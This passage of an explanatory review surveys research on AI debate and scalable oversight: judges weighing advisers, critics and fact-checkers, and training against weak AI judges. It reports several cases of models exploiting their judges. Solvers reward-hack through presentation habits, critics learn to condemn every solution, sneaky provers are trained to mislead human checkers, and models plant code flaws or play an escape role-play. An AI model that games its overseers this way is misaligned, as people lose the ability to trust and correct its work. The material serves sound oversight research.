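With no fact-checking, the larger judge believed the liar in 6 of 318 debates. When it could check one statement, it believed the liar in 28. The debates were the same, so the liar's arguments can't explain the increase. The smaller judge also did worse with two questions than with none (83 wrong verdicts against 59). Its other changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

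The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 questions, but this result comes from only 39 debates. At its original error rate of 1.9%, it would get all 39 right nearly half the time. At the 5.3% rate for five questions, it would do so about 12% of the time. The perfect score therefore suggests that the harm disappears with enough questions, but gives no real evidence that asking 20 is better than asking none. The smaller judge couldn't ask 20 questions because it ran out of room for text.

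The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without fact-checking but incorrectly with it, and found two causes. One was that the fact-checker sometimes rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater when the judge asked about it. In one case the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The fact-checker answered "no", but it should have answered "not addressed", because the description mentioned the payment without saying whether anyone disputed it. This kind of error explains about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

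In other debates, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and concluded that the liar had the better case. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of this kind. For example, a liar who argues that the blockade weakened the state can truthfully say that the state lost access to tin, but confirming this doesn't show whether the loss mattered more than the gain in iron.

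A better fact-checker would prevent many of the larger judge's mistakes, so some of the dip comes from the design of this experiment. Without the fact-checker, the larger judge was right 98% of the time, with 312 correct verdicts and only six mistakes, so checking could spoil far more verdicts than it could correct. The liars may also have been too easy to catch, since the judge did this well despite knowing nothing about the imaginary continent and having no way to test claims about it. In the published debate about the blockade, the liar admits that iron production overtook the old bronze production and that the rival lost toll income, and argues only that these facts matter less than they seem. A more determined liar would have denied both facts, and then the judge would have needed the fact-checker.

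That objection is weaker for the smaller judge, which started with 59 mistakes and still gained nothing from checking. Results may also be worse in practice. The debaters didn't adapt to the fact-checking, but a system trained to win might learn to fill its case with true statements that prove nothing.

### A threshold, a steady gain or a dip

The case of the fictional continents shows that giving a judge more facts doesn't always improve its decisions. The judge does worse when it gives a fact more weight than it deserves. Knowing the fact isn't harmful in itself, since the judge could always ignore the fact-checker and do as well as before.

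Suppose a fact-checker rejects 10% of an honest debater's statements and 20% of a liar's. A rejection then doubles the odds that the debater is a liar. A judge who was 98% sure that a debater was honest should still be 96% sure after one of that debater's statements is rejected. A judge who treats the rejection as proof of lying will switch to the other debater. A confirmed statement should change the judge's confidence even less, because the fact-checker accepts 90% of an honest debater's statements and 80% of a liar's.

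Collins made a similar mistake when he relied on an outdated fact, and the easiness effect could lead people to do the same with a simplified one. So a judge who knows a little may do worse than one who knows nothing, though the only experiment that measured this directly used a faulty fact-checker and probably weak liars. This can be avoided, since the social scientists who knew something of Collins's field marked the answers better than those who knew nothing, and the judges who knew basic economics seem to have done better in simple cases.

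The evidence for a threshold is weaker. The antitrust cases are consistent with a threshold that rises with the difficulty of the question, so that two weeks of economics is enough for a simple case and too little for a complex one. But the estimates for complex cases are so uncertain that they are also consistent with a small, steady gain from more background. A proper test would give the same judges different amounts of background on the same questions, and would set them against liars who had practised.

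If judges go wrong mainly by misreading what a fact proves, they may need training in weighing evidence more than extra facts. Irving and Askell cite Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project as a precedent. A brief course in probability made people there better at predicting world events, even though it covered none of the countries or conflicts they were asked about. The improvement was still measurable one to two years later.

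## What one adviser or two opposed experts add to a judge's accuracy

A second, opposing expert might help a judge who is bad at weighing evidence, because that expert has a reason to point out when a true fact proves less than the first expert suggests. Researchers have tested this by comparing judges who answer alone, hear one adviser, or hear two opposing experts.

How a debate between two experts compares with a single adviser depends heavily on whether the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Suppose a judge accepts an adviser's answer 90% of the time, right or wrong, on questions with two options. If the experimenter makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, as in Michael and colleagues' consultancy, the judge scores 50% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). If the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 70% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).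 A debate that brings the judge to 60% is therefore better than the adviser with assigned answers but worse than the one that chooses its own.

### Stories the judge cannot read

In the first experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for opposing answers to questions about long passages. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, either with one turn each or with two turns in a follow-up.

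Michael and colleagues had more success with strong human debaters and a story the judge could not see. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by choosing the most persuasive of several draft arguments. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With a single consultant, judges became less accurate as persuasiveness rose, because a more persuasive consultant also won more often when defending a wrong answer.

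In these experiments, a quotation can settle the question. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a character survives, and the honest one quotes a sentence about the character's funeral. The judge reads as well as the debaters do, so he or she understands the sentence. The dishonest debater can't forge a quotation to counter it.

The judge has already seen the whole ice cube question, so no quotation can settle it in this way. Almost any genuine information helps a judge who hasn't read a story and can only guess, but a judge who can see the whole question may already answer it fairly well, and a persuasive wrong argument can then make that judge less accurate.

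### Questions the judge can see

Kenton and colleagues tested consultancy, with one adviser, and debate, with two opposed experts, on nine sets of 128 two-option questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued in both, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

On questions about an article the judges couldn't see, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than it was unaided. But all the judges did better when they read the article themselves than when they relied on a debate, so the debates lost some of the information in it.

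On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. Gemma 7B became less accurate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger debater to learn from. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference to these results.

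They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, judges found the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. On questions with nothing hidden, these effects roughly cancelled out.

Hearing an opponent can make a judge reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and the two effects can cancel. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time, and a judge who hears only the adviser accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 20% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct about 76% of the time. If the judge also hears an opponent, and now accepts 88% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy is still about 76%. But the judge approves 15 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of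 20, which could matter more than overall accuracy to a patient deciding about surgery.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate with ordinary people on little-known science, with no hidden text. One question was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The other argued that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic flight proved unworkable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

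Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were not allowed to look anything up, so they could not be sure from the debate alone that any fact in it was genuine. But the honest debater mentioned Concorde, and a judge who remembered seeing it on the news could reject the other side's whole case.

Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate about it, and answered again. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Another 80 people questioned a single adviser who defended either the right or the wrong answer, and the number who were right fell from 41 (51.3%) to 39 (48.8%).

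A final score of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. If all 92 people had answered by tossing a coin, their score would be at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The debate group also began with an unusually low score, which left more room to improve.

Including Carro and colleagues' other groups gives a firmer estimate. These 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Together with the 92, they make 324 people, of whom 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) afterwards. A group this large would be unlikely to score that high by chance. The debates helped, but about two people in five still chose the wrong answer.

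The single adviser corrected 16 of the 39 people who started out wrong (41%) and misled 18 of the 41 who started out right (44%), so it was about equally persuasive in both directions. The debates corrected 58 of the 167 who started out wrong (35%) and misled 25 of the 157 who started out right (16%). The main benefit of an opponent was therefore to protect people who were already right, since it did not make correction more common.

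The single adviser also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, and from 58 to 68 in the group of 92. Confidence after a debate was some indication of accuracy. Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with the people who went on to talk with other participants, and found that 74% of answers with a confidence of at least 75 were right.

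Combining judges' votes helped a little more. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. In groups that discussed the debate, accuracy did not improve. It was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

No subject expert had checked the statements used as right and wrong answers. The debaters also had no training in winning debates, so a more practised liar might have done better.

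The same debates gave mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. With a single adviser, Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 84% to 77%. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48% with debate. These models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so an honest debater could add little to make up for the many correct answers a dishonest one could talk them out of.

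Panels of AI judges could also talk a member out of the right answer. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, then had them discuss the debate in threes. Copies in the minority gave up the right answer 26% of the time if they held the true belief, but adopted it only 18% of the time if they held the false one. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, though with three judges the change could be due to chance.

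### An adviser who is usually right

Most people who consult a chatbot have good reason to think it is usually right, which makes its mistakes harder to catch. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on this. In the smaller one, 192 people answered two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that their adviser, GPT-3.5, was right most of the time, and its direct answers were right on three questions out of four.

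On their own, people got 55% right. After chatting with the model they got 69%, or 73% if they had first read its arguments for both answers. Accepting its direct answer every time would have given them 75%. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The overall difference between 69% and 73% could be due to chance.

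The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by asking about it in several ways. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer during the conversation. The model's mistakes would have been harder to catch if it had made them consistently.

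In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half of the freelancers also received six questions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Those with this guidance got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The freelancers did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total and scored slightly lower than they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

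After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. One person who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." *Confirmation bias* attributes this to people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe and to give it too much weight.

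However, some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose a layperson's search turns up a contradiction 20% of the time when an answer is wrong and never when it is right. Finding nothing should then raise confidence in the answer from 75% to about 79%. Raising it much further is a mistake when the search was unlikely to find the problem. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research suggestions on the questions it got wrong would have pointed a layperson towards the right answer.

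These results raise doubts about Bowman and colleagues' finding that people with an AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone. *Confirmation bias* reexamines those conversations and reports that people did best on the exam questions when they never spoke to the assistant. The paper suggests that people answered what they knew and otherwise followed the assistant's advice.

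That policy can make the pair more accurate than either the person or the assistant alone, even if nobody checks an argument. If a person really knows 30% of the answers and the assistant is right on 70% of the rest, the pair scores 79%. But if the assistant is right 95% of the time and the person is wrong about a tenth of the 30% they think they know, the pair scores 93.5%, which is worse than the assistant alone. The short conversations may also have been about easier questions, so they aren't proof that talking to the assistant did harm. The researchers found no such pattern on the story questions.

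*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2023) reports a similar weakness. People who checked factual claims with a model's explanations were as accurate as people who used search results, and faster, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Seeing explanations for and against a claim reduced this reliance but was not clearly better than searching.

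People's prior beliefs offer some protection against false claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure, but less persuasive for a false claim when the person was already confident of the truth. However, people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and right.

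### Checking a critique or believing it

An opponent can be allowed to agree instead of always arguing for the other answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one copy of a model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared its verdicts with those it gave without the critic.

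They measured the judge's performance with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. If 70 solutions out of 100 are right and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is 41%. The table shows how much the critic added to this score. It also shows how often the judge did some checking of its own in a sample of cases it decided correctly.

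| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
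| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The gains in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Where the critic helped, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before.

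The researchers conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and if the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even a careful judge would gain little from a critic who is no better than the judge.

The scores alone also can't show that checking caused the gains. The judges who improved scored within 3 points of the critic, and they would have matched the critic's score by copying it every time. The transcripts are better evidence. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one success and one failure in detail.

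In the successful case, the task was to build a tree, a branching diagram that starts from a single root, with *n* points and branch sizes that added up to *s*. A branch is a point together with everything below it. With three points, the smallest total is 5, which comes from a root with two points attached directly to it (3 + 1 + 1). The program rejected only totals below *n*, so it accepted the impossible total of 3.

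Without the critic, the judge tried the examples that came with the problem, made a table of checks and approved the program. The critic stated the correct minimum, 2*n* − 1, and gave a case that the program would get wrong. This left the judge with only one small claim to test, which it would not have thought of alone. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced a case with three points and a total of 3, and changed its verdict.

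In the failed case, a program was right for every *n* from 1 upwards but wrong for *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table that included a special rule for *n* = 0 that the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. Tracing the program would have taken a few lines, because when *n* is 0 its loop never runs and it prints 4.

Later rounds of debate made no measurable difference. For the pairs that had gained from the critic, the judge's verdict after seeing only the solution and the critic's first message matched its verdict after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, a second independent adviser who defended a solution was no substitute for a critic. Elasky and colleagues caution that these results concern problems whose answers a computer can check, and that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

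### Advisers who may change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the advisers try to agree. Each adviser looks for the point on which the disagreement depends, weighs the other's evidence, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. In the debates, each adviser had to keep defending its first answer. The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two AI models had given different answers, one of them right.

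The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which could see the questions. The table shows their average scores.

| What the judge heard | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who argued independently | 57.0% |
| Two advisers who tried to agree | 62.1% |

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 19.6% to 49.2% by reducing the number of plausible answers. A judge alone had to choose among all the options, but in a debate one of the two advisers was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between them would have got 50%. On average, the judges chose between the two no better than chance. Always accepting the answer of the adviser with the better record on these questions would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of the methods.

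The judge was much less accurate on harder questions. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer in 64% of the debates between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on graduate-level science. On the harder questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, it chose the right answer in only 35%, which means it usually sided with the adviser defending the wrong answer.

Trying to agree also worked badly on those hard questions for one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They often talked each other into the wrong answer, and the judges got about 38% right, compared with 57% when the two had argued independently. The other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did much better by trying to agree, and the judges got about 61% right.

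The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. The judge GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its score depended almost entirely on the advisers. This explains why the method helped the weakest judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, it raised these judges' accuracy by an average of 6.3 points compared with debate. Two stronger groups of judges lost 3.7 and 2.8 points, probably because they could learn more from a continuing argument than from an agreed answer. These losses are small and come from a single pair of advisers.

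Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. They think a dishonest adviser would be a similar problem for debate, but it could be a worse one for their method. If a dishonest adviser persuades the honest one, the judge hears two experts agree and has no objection to examine, whereas an honest debater keeps objecting.

### What separates the judges who gained

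Judges gained most when an expert gave them something they could test with abilities they already had, such as a genuine quotation, an input that breaks a program, or a reminder of something they knew about, like Concorde. On very hard science questions, a weak judge may have nothing to test, since two debaters' claims about an unfamiliar chemical reaction can look much the same. A fact-checker could provide something to test, but judges may then give a single result too much weight, as the experiment with the imaginary continents showed.

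The size of the gap in ability between judge and experts also matters, though its effect is hard to predict. A judge as capable as the experts has little to learn from them, and a much weaker one may not follow their arguments. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate. Results for most of their AI judges fit this, but human judges still gained accuracy, even though they presumably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5.

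Knowledge and reasoning may account for the difference, and a general measure of a judge's capability would not separate the two. Gemma-3-4B answered 72% of the questions correctly before the debate, more than the human judges did, but lost that advantage after reading two opposing arguments. The human judges were much better at keeping a right answer.

How far judges responded to style is less clear. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became more accurate when both debaters were made more persuasive. If judges had responded only to style, this change should have helped the dishonest debater as much as the honest one. Kenton and colleagues also found that every model they tested was more persuasive when it defended the right answer. There is much less sign of an advantage for the right answer with a single adviser, since people in Carro and colleagues' study followed good and bad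 advice about equally often.

AI judges respond to some things that are irrelevant to the truth. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured an answer because it came first or second, and did so more in debates than when they answered alone. They also suspect that Gemini judges preferred arguments written by models of their own family. An experimenter could measure the effect of style directly by giving judges a plain and a polished version of the same argument. A judge who was actually checking the program for *n* = 0 would reach the same verdict with both versions.

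## Supervising AI through the verdicts of a weaker judge

Few of the experts in those experiments had practised on the judge who heard them, but an AI system trained on a judge's verdicts gets a great deal of practice. Training makes whatever the judge approves more common, so an argument that fools the judge may become common even if it was rare at first.

Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict on 90% of ordinary arguments but always accepts one particular kind of bad argument. At the start, 60% of a model's answers are right. Another 39% are wrong and come with ordinary arguments, and 1% are wrong and come with the bad argument. In each round of training, the model learns to reproduce the answers that the judge approved. After *n* rounds, these three kinds of answer occur in the proportions

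0.6 × 0.9^*n* : 0.39 × 0.1^*n* : 0.01.

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the judge approves | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 59% | 89% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 91% | 79% |
| 40 | 47% | 95% | 42% |
| 60 | 10% | 99% | 9% |

Training works very well for three rounds, because the judge rejects most wrong answers. But the judge also rejects one right answer in ten and never rejects the bad argument, so the ratio of bad arguments to right answers grows by about 11% every round. A developer who could see only the approval rate would see steady progress. Testing the judge before training wouldn't have given much warning either, since the judge was 89% accurate.

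### Approval without correctness

An early case of this came in 2024, when Wen and colleagues found that human raters approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. A Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, followed the process for much longer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given.

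The researchers trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training initially solved slightly fewer than the judge but soon surpassed it. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

The judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 73% and then fell. The model had learned to win approval through habits of presentation that had nothing to do with mathematics. One of these habits appeared in about 90% of answers when training was 30% complete, and in almost all answers by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, though the judge was the same model throughout.

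In their post about the study, the researchers suggest that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will lead the AI to exploit the judge's flaws unless something prevents it. Stopping early would help, but developers would have to know when to stop. They could see when accuracy peaks if they had an answer key, but then they would have little need for the judge.

### Training with an opponent

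An opponent doesn't have to expose a bad argument every time. In the example above, the judge would only need to reject the bad argument more often than it rejected right answers. Each round of training would then make the bad argument rarer.

The DeepMind researchers tested this by adding a critic, which was the same model as the solver in a different role. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. If it accepted the solution in six of those votes, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The model improved in both roles through training.

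With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic gained only two percentage points over training on the judge's verdicts alone, or about 45% of the difference between that and training on the answer key. Accuracy also did not collapse, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key could then train for a long time without having to guess when to stop. In preliminary tests, using ready-made critics that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

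The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, it won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but could also keep it from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers think that, with current models, debate training by default teaches debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

They then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. This judge was much easier to exploit. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a critic alone. Many of the critic's accusations were still false. The researchers accept some false accusations because they would keep only the solver's first answer in actual use, and the rest of the debate is there to make the training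 signal more accurate.

False accusations had a larger effect in Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a solver and a critic on easier mathematics problems with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The critic had the last word and learned to condemn every solution in strong language. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its verdicts became much less accurate. Yet the solver's answers kept improving and ended up more accurate than when it trained without a critic.

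This is possible because the solver, like the physicist paid by a layperson, gains from being right as long as the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If the judge approves 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, most of its verdicts on a good solver will be mistaken, but the solver's expected reward is still four times as large for a right answer as for a wrong one. The example at the start went wrong because a wrong answer was more likely to be approved than a right one.

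Wells and colleagues present only one set of training runs, and they had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the method without a critic. The model could already solve most of the problems, so they had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Possible remedies for the false accusations include penalising a critic when the solver shows that its objection is baseless, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Wells and colleagues don't know whether such changes would stop the false accusations or only make them subtler.

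Two smaller experiments used selection instead of training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, had a model write up to 20 programs for each of ten problems and kept the one the judge ranked first. This raised the approval rate but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed the effect. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* similarly found that a more capable single adviser made a fixed judge less accurate, while more capable debaters did not. But debate was barely better than having the same judge look at several random parts of each image and combining its verdicts. The opponent there seems to have limited exploitation of the judge without doing much to help the judge reach the right answer.

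### Answers written for a checker

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check more easily. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to solve school mathematics problems and had a much smaller model, the verifier, check the solutions. A "helpful" solver earned rewards when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" solver when the verifier accepted its wrong ones. Between rounds, the verifier learned from the answer key which solutions had been wrong.

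The verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate on the helpful solver's work but less accurate on the sneaky solver's, so the training also produced a model that was better at misleading people. The verifier could correct its blind spots only because it had an answer key, which is missing in the cases where people most need a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* distinguishes these games, which aim for reasoning that is easy to follow, from debate, which aims for true conclusions.

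Making answers look easy to check doesn't work. When the DeepMind researchers used no critic and asked their solver to write numbered steps of limited length, accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell quickly. They think following the format may have left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

They also tried to train a critic to help the judge reach the correct verdict, using the answer key to reward it. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was very slow to learn how to convince the judge. A weak judge may be so stubborn or inconsistent that an honest expert who knows the truth gains little by explaining it. This limits what training the expert can achieve unless the judge also improves.

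### Human judges and juries

All these training studies used AI judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can sway human judges. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for longer or more technical-sounding arguments. The debaters could not invent evidence.

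Either side could use the style, and using it moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four styles seemed to have an effect, but the groups were too small to confirm any of the effects separately. People who correctly identified which side used such a style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so 8.6 points is probably more than an average attempt would achieve. Training would also select for success, though, and over many more attempts. People were also more accurate when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63% against 41%). There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may be partly because some stories were easier.

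More judges could help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges vote on each answer in the example at the start, and each has a different blind spot. At least two of them will accept a right answer 97% of the time. The argument that always fools one judge now has to fool at least one of the other two as well, which happens only 19% of the time. Training would quickly make that argument rarer. But if all three judges share the blind spot, the argument still always succeeds, and adding more judges with the same blind spot would not help.

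*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a theoretical case for such juries. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI judges and found that juries of seven were no more accurate than juries of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member juries from 58% to 64%. The accuracy of juries made up of copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%, but this drop could be due to chance.

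The diverse juries varied both the models and the personal characteristics the models had to adopt, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. The debaters also hadn't trained against any of these juries. Debaters trained against a jury might learn to find arguments that fool a majority, and Voudouris and colleagues stress that juries have to withstand this.

### As the gap in ability widens

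Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often supervision succeeds when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. They treat supervision as a game and give each model a rating, as in chess. If the system's rating is *D* points higher than the supervisor's, the supervisor wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

The supervisor therefore wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time with a 200-point deficit and 9% with a 400-point deficit.

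These ratings measure skill at only one game, so Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers, to connect them with general ability. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when the model can't play any better. How a gap in general ability affects supervision depends on how steep this line is for each side.

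They measured this in four games. In one, a judge heard a debate. In another, a model planted a flaw in a program and a supervisor looked for it. The other two were Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a company. On one set of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the programming game, the model planting flaws gained more from extra ability than the supervisor did, mainly because stronger models planted more flaws that worked, though these flaws were no harder to spot.

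Engels and colleagues estimate that supervision of a system 400 points above its supervisor in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the escape game. The success rates fall as the gap grows. The debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. These are projections from simplified games in which models had instructions to deceive, so they are more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how often real supervision would fail.

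### A chain of supervisors

The estimates already assume that supervisors use a chain with the best number of steps. At each step, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability between each supervisor and the model it supervises, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose that a supervisor has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. If the final system is 800 points more capable than the first supervisor, the first supervisor has a 400-point deficit when supervising it directly and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each contest is even, so both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. A fifth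 step would slightly lower the chain's success rate.

Without the initial advantage, a chain does worse than direct supervision. If a supervisor has even odds against a system of equal ability and the final gap is 400 points, direct supervision again succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps gives each step a 24% chance of success, so the chain succeeds only 6% of the time. A chain is therefore useful only if checking is easier than deceiving for models of similar ability.

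The DeepMind researchers expect developers to use something like a chain, in which each generation of models judges the training of the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could fail even if no model intends harm. The paper examines a plan in which AI systems do the research that shows whether their successors are safe. Some of this research has no clear standard of success, and people are systematically bad at judging it.

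Training on people's approval leaves mostly the errors that people miss. If reviewers catch 90% of one kind of error and 20% of another, and the two kinds start out equally common, eight out of nine remaining errors will be of the second kind. Copies of the same model may also make the same errors in their research, so several checks that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step as if the steps were independent, though they acknowledge that real steps may affect one another. Their model also treats failure as a lost game and doesn't include whether anyone would notice it. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a failure that looks like success, because people would then trust the new model to supervise the next one.

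### The argument and the reason for the answer

Even a sound argument doesn't show why the model gave its answer. Suppose a model recommends a software package and correctly explains that it is secure. The model may have chosen it because similar recommendations won approval in training, and written the explanation afterwards. If the judge can confirm that the package is secure, this recommendation is fine. But the explanation would be poor evidence that the next package the model recommends, which nobody checks, will also be secure.

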